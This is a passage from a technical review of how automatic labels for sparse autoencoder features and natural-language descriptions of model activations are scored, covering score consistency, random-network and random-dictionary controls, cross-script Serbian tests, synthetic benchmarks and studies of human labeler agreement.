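A low ICC across corpora may reflect a real property of the features. One Pythia feature got a label about bacteria and infection when the passages came from general text, and one about computer viruses when they came from computer code. Both labels had high simulation scores. The feature may respond to a broad idea of infection that each corpus shows only in part. A feature for legal language could also rightly score high on court documents and low on recipes.

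That kind of explanation doesn't apply to the random samples. Each contained ten passages from the same 100 top-activating examples, so the feature and the type of text stayed the same. An ICC near zero here means that a feature's score depends mostly on which passages were sampled. If someone used two different samples to pick the ten Apertus features with the best simulation or detection scores, the two lists would overlap about as much as lists picked at random.

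The labels changed much less than the scores. For one feature, all five samples led to almost the same label, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. Its simulation scores ranged from −0.177 to 0.729, while its detection score was 0.650 every time. Van der Ben and colleagues attribute the variation to the passages used for scoring. Getting similar labels each time therefore doesn't show that a score is reliable.

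Some of this inconsistency probably comes from short tests. Each detection score relied on 20 passages, so a different answer on one passage would move it by 0.05, about as much as scores typically varied between features. In the simulation results for Pythia, all features' scores also tended to rise or fall together from sample to sample, with averages between −0.12 and 0.52. A shared shift would lower the ICC without changing the features' ranking, but the ranking changed as well.

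For every score and both models, the four choices together accounted for more of the variation than the design of the SAE. So if one paper reports higher scores for its SAE than another paper does, the difference may come from the passages or the judge. The researchers used only one judge model, so they could not measure how much the choice of judge matters.

The study tests whether scores are consistent, not whether the labels are true. A test that always scored short labels above accurate ones could have an excellent ICC. Inconsistent scores are still a problem for anyone who wants to know whether a label is true, because drawing another sample doesn't change how true the label is.

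### Separate scores for separate uses

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) scores label quality on four separate measures, so that a high score on one can't hide a low score on another.

Clarity measures whether someone could use the label to write text that activates the feature. A language model writes texts that fit the label, and the researchers compare how strongly the feature activates on these and on ordinary passages. If P is the probability that a text written from the label activates the feature more strongly than an ordinary passage, clarity is |2P − 1|. It is 0 when P is 0.5 (chance level) and 0.8 when P is 0.9.

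Responsiveness uses the same formula but compares existing passages that clearly fit the label with others that do not. Purity uses the same passages and falls when the feature activates strongly on those that do not fit. Faithfulness measures whether steering the feature makes the model write more about the concept in the label. If 10% of the model's texts mention the concept with the feature switched off, and 28% do with the most effective steering, faithfulness is (0.28 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or 0.2.

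One feature was labeled "belt" but responded to the expression "under someone's belt", as in "she had ten wins under her belt". Its responsiveness and purity were high because the passages that activated it did contain the word. Its clarity was low because texts about ordinary belts didn't activate it. The label might be good enough for someone browsing the feature's top-activating examples, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know what else activates it.

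Which labelling method is best also depends on the measure. Labels based on top-activating examples had an average clarity of 0.57 and a faithfulness of 0.21, while labels based on the words a feature makes more likely had a clarity of 0.38 and a faithfulness of 0.29. A researcher who wants to find relevant passages could reasonably prefer the first set, and one who wants to steer the model could prefer the second, even if they agree on the facts.

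Puri and colleagues also examined another team's labels for Llama 3.1 8B, which came from a labeler trained on labels with high simulation scores. The 10% of labels with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and were worse on purity. Selecting for simulation score had favoured labels for features that also responded to unrelated things.

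FADE relies on language models to write and rate texts, which can introduce biases. Puri and colleagues warn that a language model may mention the language in a feature's label only when it isn't English. For example, it might label a feature for weather in English "weather" and a feature for weather in Spanish "weather in Spanish". An auditor who used the "weather" feature to study how a model discusses weather in general could miss what it writes in Spanish. This bias need not come from anyone's purpose, since a labeler could produce it just by treating English as the default.

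### Features that miss matching texts

If a feature is inactive on a text that fits its label, either the label or the feature could be the problem. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separated these possibilities by testing features without using labels. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the fraction of the new passages that activate it.

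They tested features from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with automatic label scores of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Most features did well, which does not support Parkhamchuk and Payne's description of the study as finding that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity. Still, a high label score did not rule out serious gaps. With such a gap, a feature labelled "harmful requests" could miss most harmful requests even if every passage that activated it was a harmful request.

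The new passages might have failed to activate the features because they were bad imitations. To check this, raters compared 62 of the failed passages with real examples, without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the failed passages and 83% of genuine activating passages indistinguishable from passages known to activate the feature. The researchers had to exclude many features, including rare ones and those that stopped responding when the passages were shortened, so the figures may not apply to features that depend on a long context.

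In early trials, adding an automatic label to the instructions made the new passages less likely to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues think some labels were too general, so a label can be less informative than the examples it summarises.

Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew wider. Puri and colleagues found a similar pattern for labels, which scored lower on all four FADE measures for a dictionary of about 65,000 features than for one of about 16,000. They suggest that narrower concepts are harder to put into words. Better wording would probably solve only part of the problem, because Tian and colleagues found that features in wider dictionaries also miss more of the texts they might be expected to respond to.

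### Descriptions that rebuild an activation

A natural language autoencoder describes a model's whole state at one token instead of giving a lasting label to one feature. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). They judge a description by how well a second model can rebuild the original activations from it.

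One language model, the verbalizer, receives the activations h from one layer at one token and writes a few short paragraphs about them. Another, the reconstructor, reads only this text and produces an estimate ĥ of h. Training makes the error ‖h − ĥ‖² small on average. An SAE has a similar error term, but it rebuilds the activations from feature strengths rather than ordinary language.

Both models start as copies of the model under study. At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received activations as input, so the researchers first train it to imitate summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They then use reinforcement learning to favour descriptions that allow a better reconstruction, with a penalty that helps keep the text readable. After the first stage, the reconstructions accounted for 30–40% of the variation in the activations, and by the end of training they accounted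 for 60–80%.

Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, which suggests that the reconstructor relied on the descriptions' ordinary meaning rather than a secret code. The two models could in principle have developed such a code, since the reconstruction error does not depend on whether people can understand the text.

The descriptions helped the researchers understand some of Claude Opus 4.6's behaviour. An early version sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. In another test, Opus had to complete a rhyme that would normally end in "rabbit". The researchers changed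 "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, rebuilt the activations from both versions, and steered the model with the difference between them. About half the time, the model then rhymed on "mouse" or "house".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see an advantage in not asking the verbalizer a specific question. If researchers asked whether the model thought a user was Russian, the question would suggest an answer, so a description that mentions Russian unprompted is better evidence.

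Researchers' assumptions can still enter through the summaries used in the first stage. The researchers asked Claude to imagine what a language model reading the text must be "thinking about", and suggested types of feature to mention, such as grammar, genre and the direction of an argument. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The style of the summaries persisted through the later training, and some of the assumptions about what is worth mentioning may have too.

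The descriptions also contain many false claims about the text the model was reading, and longer training did not make these less common. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source the passage did not mention. Claims were more reliable when they concerned broad themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Claims about what the model believes are harder to check, because researchers cannot compare them with a text. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it could also infer things the activations do not contain.

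Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activations, which it may still describe wrongly. The wrong Korean source, for instance, could still help the reconstructor because it points to Korean history. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own results support this argument. Deleting false claims related to the text worsened the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false claims. Deleting true claims worsened it most, but the pattern was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

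*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges each claim separately, by whether it is true of the activations. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) also measures whether claims are supported separately from whether they are useful. It found that, with the standard training method, descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also contained more unsupported details. A training signal based on a range of possible activations, instead of a single one, kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth in unsupported details.

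In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether the descriptions help with auditing tasks, such as noticing that a model made something up or that a misleading hint influenced it. Performance improved on every task early in training but later declined on some. The autoencoder that reconstructs activations best may therefore not be the best one for an audit.

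## Controlled experiments with random networks and fixed meanings

A label's score is hard to interpret without knowing what score the same procedure gives when there is nothing to find. As a control, researchers can remove what the label is supposed to reveal, for instance by replacing the trained network with a random one, and check whether the score falls. They can also hold fixed what the label is supposed to track, such as the meaning of a sentence, and check whether the feature still responds when everything else changes. The right control depends on the claim, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out. For example, a feature for a grammatical pattern should still respond when the words change, but a feature for a particular word need not.

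### Patterns in random directions

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran an early control on single neurons in the language model BERT. Two annotators looked for a pattern in the ten sentences that activated each neuron most strongly. They did the same with the top ten sentences for random directions in BERT's activation space and with sets of ten sentences drawn at random, without knowing which sets were random. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the 25 neurons, 82% of the 33 random directions, and 14% of the 29 random sets.

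The random directions did so well partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other. The top sentences also depend on the corpus. One neuron's were questions about the meaning of songs in one corpus and dated historical events in another. A label such as "song titles" would have been true of the sentences the annotators saw, but it would not have shown that BERT used the neuron to keep track of songs.

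In *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of predicting clinical trial outcomes, 46% of SAE features passed the standard detection test, which uses the most strongly activating passages, compared with 25% of neurons and 20% of random directions. When the test also included weakly activating passages, these figures fell to 25%, 7% and 4%. Training an SAE clearly helped, most of all on the weak activations that labelers often don't see. But one in five random directions passed the standard test, so a pass is only modest evidence about any single feature.

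### Labels for networks that learned nothing

A random direction in a trained network can still reflect what the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) removed that learning. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on random versions of the same models. For some versions, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. For others, they kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input, and randomised the other weights. They also used the Pythia models as they were before training. A version of Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features from each SAE and then judged the labels, mainly by fuzzing.

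The researchers also ran a noise control, in which labelling should fail. They took a trained model and gave each token a new list of random numbers every time it appeared. The word "papers" therefore had different numbers at each occurrence, so no feature could track it. As expected, scores were close to chance.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, and both were far above the noise control. The gap between the trained and randomised versions was wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that label scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Scores rose with model size for every version except the noise control. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because larger models had wider dictionaries, whose more specific features are easier to recognise from a label.

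Their proposed explanation for the overlap is that random networks preserve structure already present in language. Any given word appears in only a few passages, so text is sparse before a network processes it. Suppose the input at one token is

x = Dz

where z records which few of many possible items are present, and each column of D is the direction for one item. A random layer that multiplies this input by a matrix W gives

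Wx = (WD)z

The same few items are present, but each has a new direction, which an SAE can learn. Real layers also contain steps that are not simple multiplications. In small simulations, these steps preserved the sparse structure, and random layers sometimes made their outputs sparser than their inputs. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more. Preserved structure seems the better explanation for the labels, because a labeler would have nothing to describe if the extra sparsity had no connection to words.

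The labels show how a concept can come from the labeler. In an untrained Pythia model, one feature was active on the word "trainers" in passages about tennis, medical training equipment and sports shoes. Its label began "Nouns denoting people who train others". In a randomised model, a feature active on "Stark" in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark" got a label about people or entities with authority over something. "The word 'trainers'" would have been a true label for the first feature, since it responded to that word. On a purely correlational theory of content, the feature even represents the word. But "people who train others" implies that the network could distinguish coaches from shoes, which it had no chance to learn.

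Randomising a network can therefore expose purpose in attribution, but it cannot show whether a labeler's purposes or mere habit caused the mistake. It cannot detect purpose in selection or in boundary, because the label "the word 'trainers'" remains true of the feature whatever led someone to choose it or to count "trainer" as well. Labels that match human words can also score well for a network that has learned nothing, which weakens one possible argument for the natural abstraction hypothesis.

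Heap and colleagues found a measure that does separate trained networks from random ones. For each feature, they calculated the share pₜ of its total activation that fell on each token t in its top-activating examples, and then the entropy of those shares:

H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A feature that is active only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one whose activation is spread equally over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, the average entropy rose from early to late layers. In random models, it was generally lower and did not rise this way. The noise control had high entropy, but its labels failed. The trained model also had features with both high entropy and good label scores, so a single label described them even though they responded to many different words.

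Entropy is only a rough guide to what a feature has learned. A feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't" has zero entropy, even though it depends on context. One that responds to every capitalised word has high entropy but isn't very abstract. The overlap in scores may also be specific to language. Heap and colleagues cite a chess study by Karvonen and colleagues in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the input the way a word is.

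### Random parts in the autoencoder

Another control leaves the model intact and randomises part of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of this control on Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of about 74,000 features. In the first, they fixed the directions at random values. In the second, the directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In the third, they fixed the encoder's weights, and the SAE learned only the decoder and each feature's activation threshold.

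GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 features from each SAE and judged each label by detection on 100 passages. Average accuracy was 0.90 for the normal SAE and 0.87 for the looser version. The gap may be real, since Chanin (2026) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that the average label score of another dictionary for the same model had a standard deviation of only 0.004 across repeated runs, although van der Ben and colleagues showed that scores for single features can vary widely. But 0.03 is a small gain from learning the directions freely.

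Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual tests cannot establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. Their comparison is only limited evidence against feature labels. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still turn by 37 degrees, which is enough to reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any other direction in such a large space. The encoder could also learn when each feature should be active, which is all the label test measures. With a fixed encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Label scores therefore depend on what the SAE has learned about when to activate a feature, but they are weak evidence of whether the feature's direction is right.

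In another test, more closely related to people's purposes, Korznikov and colleagues chose concepts such as sentiment, profession and language. For each concept, they picked the one feature in each dictionary that best distinguished passages with the concept from those without it, and measured how well it classified them. At one sparsity setting, accuracy was 0.70 for the normal SAE, 0.70 for the version with fixed random directions and 0.65 for the version with a random encoder, compared with 0.50 for guessing. In a dictionary with tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

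An auditor who searches a dictionary for "deception" will find a best match whether or not the SAE has learned such a feature, and will probably label that match "deception". The auditor's purpose then directly influences the label. To guard against this, the auditor can run the same search on a random dictionary of the same width. If the best match there is nearly as good, the original match is weak evidence that the model has the concept.

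### The same sentence in different scripts

Researchers can test whether a feature tracks a meaning by changing the text while keeping the meaning the same. Serbian suits this test because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic, and a fixed rule converts one script to the other without loss. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used 300 sentences from news, educational and travel texts, each in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote paraphrases, which native speakers checked and corrected. For comparison, each sentence was also paired with an unrelated sentence of similar length in the same language and script.

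Karne ran the sentences through Gemma-3-27B and recorded which SAE features were active at the final token. The overlap between two sentences is the number of features active on both, divided by the number active on at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

English sentences and their Russian paraphrases had an average overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for English sentences and unrelated Russian ones. If each sentence activates 22 features, about the average in one middle layer, a matching pair shares about twelve features and an unrelated pair about five. The overlap peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. The same Serbian sentence written in two scripts had an overlap of 0.73, and paraphrases within a language had an overlap of 0.63.

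These results are evidence that some features track meaning. An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase have few tokens in common, so a network that only preserved the identity of words would be unlikely to represent them as more alike than an unrelated pair. Karne did not run the comparison on a random network, which would have tested this directly.

To test the labels, Karne next selected features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and looked them up on Neuronpedia, a public directory of features. Claude Sonnet had written the labels there. Another language model discarded labels that described spelling, formatting or a particular language, leaving labels such as "tourism" and "diseases and conditions". Karne then measured how often the selected features were inactive on other versions of the same sentence. The table gives these miss rates.

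| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian in Latin script | Serbian in Cyrillic script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the average miss rate for the two Serbian scripts was 30.1%, about four times the rate for English paraphrases. At layer 16, it was 1.4 times the English rate. One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian.

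The selection method makes the gap between languages look larger. Karne tested only features that responded to both an English sentence and a Russian one. The English paraphrase and the Russian original reword those same sentences, so a feature that depends partly on English or Russian vocabulary is more likely to respond to them. Nothing in the selection favoured features that respond to Serbian. Karne therefore treats the cross-language figures as upper bounds. The comparison between the Serbian scripts avoids this problem because the selection used neither Serbian version. At layer 53, features missed Cyrillic sentences 1.35 times as often as Latin ones (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48). At layer 16 there was no clear difference.

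The miss rates may follow this order because features respond most reliably to the forms most common in the training data. English makes up 40–45% of pages in a large public crawl of the web, Russian 6–7% and Serbian less than 0.3%, and Serbian web users appear to write more often in Latin script than in Cyrillic. The matching order does not establish the cause, however. A more general feature may also have been active in place of the one that missed.

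The miss rates reflect the features more than their labels, so they cannot be used as the rate at which labels are wrong. When Karne repeated the analysis without discarding any labels, the results hardly changed. Karne also inspected 60 of the misses by hand. In 92% of them, the label described the feature's top-activating examples at least partly, but only 58% of the missed sentences contained the labelled concept. One feature labelled "emergency preparedness", for example, had responded to the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiations with prisoners. In such cases, the label did not explain the response in English and Russian, and it gave no reason to expect one in Serbian.

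Even so, the experiment shows how a label can imply a wider range than its evidence supports. Like the "weather" label that Puri and colleagues warn about, "diseases" mentions no language, so a reader may assume that the feature covers every language even if the labeler saw mostly English passages. Karne did not vary the examples that labelers saw, so this explanation remains an inference. When Karne used labels from Gemini instead of Claude, the ratio between the scripts at layer 53 was almost the same, at 1.36, which suggests that the difference between scripts lies in the features. More varied examples would let a labeler record the exception for Serbian, though the features would still not respond to it.

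Experiments that hold meaning fixed can therefore detect purpose in attribution when an auditor needs a detector that works in all languages but credits a feature with a concept it follows in only some of them. The manual check is also relevant to purpose in boundary. The labelled concept was clearly present in 42% of the missed sentences and only partly present in another 16%, which together make up the 58%. Another of Karne's examples pairs a feature labelled "damage" with a sentence about water spilling over a levee. An insurer and an engineer could reasonably disagree about whether that sentence describes damage, and so about whether the feature missed anything.

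### Tests with built-in answers

None of these experiments has a known correct label for each feature, but researchers can build correct answers into artificial data. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 directions active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When some directions were much rarer than others, as some words are in language, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of all the directions, almost all among the most common. Their reconstructions still accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43% of the directions. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another design recovered three out of 3,200.

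These activations were simpler than real ones because each direction occurred independently. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) added correlations and hierarchies to a larger artificial dataset. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe it as a lower-bound test, since an SAE design that fails when activations really are sums of fixed directions is unlikely to work on a language model. A labeler cannot make up for such a failure, because if a rare concept has no feature of its own, the labeler can at best describe some other feature correctly.

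Artificial directions have no meaning in ordinary language, however, so Chanin notes that researchers cannot use them to test automatic labels.

For *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) created more than 2,000 functions whose behaviour they specified. Some worked on numbers or strings of letters, and 140 responded to a single concept such as "plants and botany". In these 140, a small language model, Vicuna-13B, scored from 0 to 1 how closely a word fitted the hidden concept. The average score was 0.85 for words that people had associated with the concept and 0.08 for unrelated words.

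Language models then had to describe the functions. Some were given the function's outputs for a fixed set of ten words, two of which were related to the concept. Others worked as agents and chose their own words to test. A judge model used each description to try to pick the right word from three. On functions for concepts, GPT-4 had a success rate of 0.56 when it chose its own words and 0.89 when it received the fixed set. Agents tended to start with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which don't help identify a function for arachnids or *The New York Times*. Across all types of function, the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Current models would probably do better.

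In one test, the hidden concept was "road transport". When GPT-4 tested the function, "car" and "bus" scored about 0.98, "bicycle" 0.41, "train" 0.13 and "helicopter" almost 0. GPT-4 then described the function as responding to "ground transportation vehicles". That label is close, but it includes trains, even though "train" had scored low. The score for "bicycle" was also low, although bicycles travel on roads, so even the built-in answer depends on what Vicuna classifies as "road transport".

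Labelers also missed exceptions that the researchers had added on purpose. One function gave the capital of any country except those in Asia. For such functions, two of the ten test items came from the exception, so a description that ignored it could still get the other eight right. The exception resembles the gap that absorption leaves in a feature for words that start with S, but here the researchers knew exactly where the gap was and could test it.

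Built-in answers can reveal purpose in attribution, because a description of the wrong concept leads to wrong predictions. They can also reveal purpose in boundary if the tests include cases near the edge, such as trains. They cannot reveal purpose in selection, because the judge tests only predictions, and two different true descriptions can both pass. To detect it, researchers would have to give several labelers the same function but different purposes and compare their descriptions.

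## Studies of labelers: disagreement and repeated labels

Two people may label a feature differently even when they study it for the same reason. To attribute a disagreement to differences in the labelers' purposes, researchers first need to know how much labelers disagree when they all have the same task.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

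κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the two people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each picked answers at random but used each answer as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose two people sort 100 features into "well explained" and "noisy". They agree that 50 are well explained and 30 are noisy, so they agree on 80% of the features. They disagree on the other 20, and each calls half of these well explained. Each person therefore calls 60% of all the features well explained, and by chance they would agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / 0.48, or 0.58. If they instead agreed that 80 features were well explained and disagreed on the other 20 in the same way, they would still agree on 80%. But kappa would fall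 to −0.11, because two people who each call 90% of features well explained would agree on 82% by chance.

Agreement also depends on the question. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divided the activations of two language models into regions, each with its own directions of variation, as an alternative to SAE features. Three people without special training agreed perfectly on whether each of 29 regions covered a broad theme or a narrow pattern such as a single word. Graduate students in language processing judged whether each of 58 directions tracked differences in meaning or in grammatical form, and their average kappa was only 0.29. The students' question resembles the choice between the labels "coffee" and "the letters 'coff'", and their low agreement shows that people with identical instructions can disagree about what sort of thing a direction tracks.

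GPT-5-mini answered the same question, and its average kappa with the students was 0.44, higher than the students' average with each other. This can happen when a model's answers are close to the majority view, so the higher kappa does not show that the answers were correct.

### Three experts and 16,384 features

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, asked three interpretability researchers to check the labels in a dictionary of 16,384 features for Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, the experts could read passages from across its range of activation strengths, along with labels from three language models. They sorted the features into five categories. A feature was "well explained" if the labels fitted its passages and "noisy" if the passages had no coherent pattern. "Missed syntax" meant that the labels left out a pattern in form, such as a shared prefix, and "missed context" meant that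 they left out a shared topic or tone. "Incoherent splitting" meant that two features divided one concept arbitrarily.

Each expert worked for about two hours and sorted 85 to 106 features into these categories by hand. A classifier trained on that expert's choices then sorted the rest. In the table, the first number is the expert's own count and the number in brackets is the final total.

| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
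|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 41 (8,403) | 40 (7,567) | 61 (7,319) |
| Noisy | 16 (7,123) | 20 (7,369) | 25 (7,613) |
| Missed syntax | 3 (70) | 6 (1,187) | 4 (820) |
| Missed context | 2 (731) | 3 (243) | 2 (590) |
| Incoherent splitting | 26 (57) | 16 (18) | 14 (42) |

The experts' totals for the two largest categories are similar, but the experts may have put different features in them. We can learn little about the experts from the totals for the rare categories. The classifier turned Expert 1's three examples of missed syntax into 70 features and Expert 2's six into 1,187, a difference that may come mostly from the classifier itself.

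Kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.481 to 0.663. The direct evidence is limited because only 33 features were categorized by hand by more than one expert. The software also directed the experts towards ambiguous features, so they might have agreed more on typical ones.

The three experts disagreed mainly about how strict to be when choosing between "well explained" and "noisy". They all had the same task, so strictness can vary even when the stated purpose does not. A difference in purpose could also shift the boundary between the two ratings, because someone browsing a dictionary can tolerate exceptions that would make a label useless to an auditor.

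The order in which people see the evidence may also matter. Expert 2 read the language models' suggestions before the passages. For one feature the suggestion was "missing", and the expert looked for that idea, found few matches and decided that the labels needed revision. On a second look, the expert noticed phrases such as "citation omitted", which express the same idea, and changed the verdict to "well explained". The expert reversed two more verdicts in this way. Kim and colleagues attribute the reversals to anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first suggestion one sees. The other two experts formed their own view from the passages first and showed no such pattern. Three reversals by one person are weak evidence, and in the "missing" case the suggestion led the expert to reject a good label rather than accept a bad one.

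Expert 1 found a problem that agreement between labelers would not have revealed. One feature seemed to respond to every word beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", except "state". Another feature responded only to "state". This looks like absorption, which labelers who see one feature at a time are likely to miss. The expert noticed it because the software showed the two features side by side.

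Kim and colleagues needed correct answers to judge the experts' accuracy, but none exist for these features. One author and the language model Claude Opus 4.8 each categorised the 233 features that at least one expert had sorted by hand. The author then read the model's reasons and settled the final answers, without seeing the experts' choices. Kim and colleagues describe the result as a standard for comparison that reflects the author's interpretation. It is in effect a fourth opinion, open to the same anchoring they warn about.

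By this standard, the experts' choices had a macro-F1 score (the F1 score averaged over the five categories) of 0.60 to 0.65, while the classifier's had 0.23 to 0.29. A rule that used only automatic scores identified 10% of the noisy features and classed 58% of them as well explained. The experts identified 67–87% of them, depending on the session. So the experts and the author mostly agreed that automatic scores pass many features with no clear pattern.

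Combining all three experts' answers raised the overall macro-F1 score to 0.62, from about 0.4 for each expert's full session. Most of the improvement came from replacing the classifier's answers with human ones, which produced a net gain of 158 correct answers. Majority votes among the experts added only nine. The study therefore gives little evidence that voting among labelers makes labels more accurate.

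### Picking the odd passage out

Some labelers may disagree only in wording, since two people can recognise the same pattern and describe it differently. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoided this problem with a test that uses no labels. A person reads five passages with some tokens highlighted. Four activate a feature to a similar degree and the fifth does not activate it. The person has to pick out the fifth, and would be right 20% of the time by guessing.

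The researchers took the test themselves on 56 features from the small model SmolLM2 135M. They averaged 65% accuracy, and 78% when the four passages came from the strongest tenth of a feature's activations. Their accuracy was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven. So people can often recognise a feature's pattern without a label.

On a smaller set of 40 features, two people's results had a correlation of 0.87. This figure isn't directly comparable to the experts' kappas, because kappa compares two people's answers case by case, while Paulo and Belrose compared two people's accuracy on each feature. If one person scored 40%, 60% and 80% on three features and another scored 60%, 80% and 100%, the correlation would be a perfect 1, although the second person did better every time. Two people could also both score 80% on the same feature when one thought the four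 passages were threats and the other thought they were commands. The result shows that people tend to find the same features easy or hard, but not that they would choose the same labels. Each person also saw only three to five sets of passages per feature.

A person might even pick the right passage without recognising any pattern, because the highlighted tokens in the odd passage were random and may have looked arbitrary next to the others. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a related shortcut in a test with images. Participants saw some images that strongly activated a unit in an image model and some that hardly activated it, then chose which of two new images would activate it. When the researchers replaced the strongly activating images with uninformative ones from the middle of the range, participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the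 time for one model and 53.6% for another, where guessing would give 50%. Participants could rule out the new image that resembled the non-activating examples. An earlier study had ranked the first model as easier to interpret, but correcting for these baselines reversed the ranking.

Paulo and Belrose also gave the odd-passage test to language models. The scores of the four larger models correlated at 0.85 to 0.91 with each other and at 0.77 to 0.84 with a person's. This gap may be partly because the person saw fewer sets of passages, which makes the human scores less precise. If the rest is real, agreement between several language models slightly overstates how well their judgements match people's. The person's accuracy on a feature correlated at only 0.50 with the detection score of its automatic label, so detection scores are a rough guide to how easily people can recognise a feature.

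### Naming features in image models

Colin and colleagues asked people to describe features in their own words, to avoid the problems of multiple choice. They trained SAEs on six image models and analysed responses from 377 participants. For each feature, participants saw nine images that strongly activated it, maps of where it was active in each, and an artificial image designed to activate it. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image, and others wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence.

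The table compares a supervised model, which learned from images that people had sorted into named classes, with four newer "foundation" models of similar size. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images with accompanying text. A location score of 50 is chance level. The agreement score is the average similarity in meaning between different people's descriptions of the same feature, as measured by a language model.

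| Measure | Supervised | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location score | 86 | 71 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Agreement between descriptions | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence (out of 5) | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

People agreed most about the supervised model's features, possibly because its training taught it categories that people had already named. If so, human purposes shaped the features before anybody labelled them. But CLIP also learned from human language, and people did not agree much about its features, so training on human language is not enough to produce agreement. Colin and colleagues found higher agreement for models whose features were active in compact areas of an image, which give people something definite to name. Six models are too few to establish either explanation.

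They also suggest that foundation models may develop useful representations that people cannot easily understand, much as Hewitt and colleagues expect systems that surpass people to do. However, they found no significant correlation between a model's performance and how well people understood its features, though with only six models they could easily have missed one.

DINOv2 had the highest confidence and the lowest agreement. A labeler's confidence is therefore poor evidence that anyone else would choose the same label.

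### Applying a label to new images

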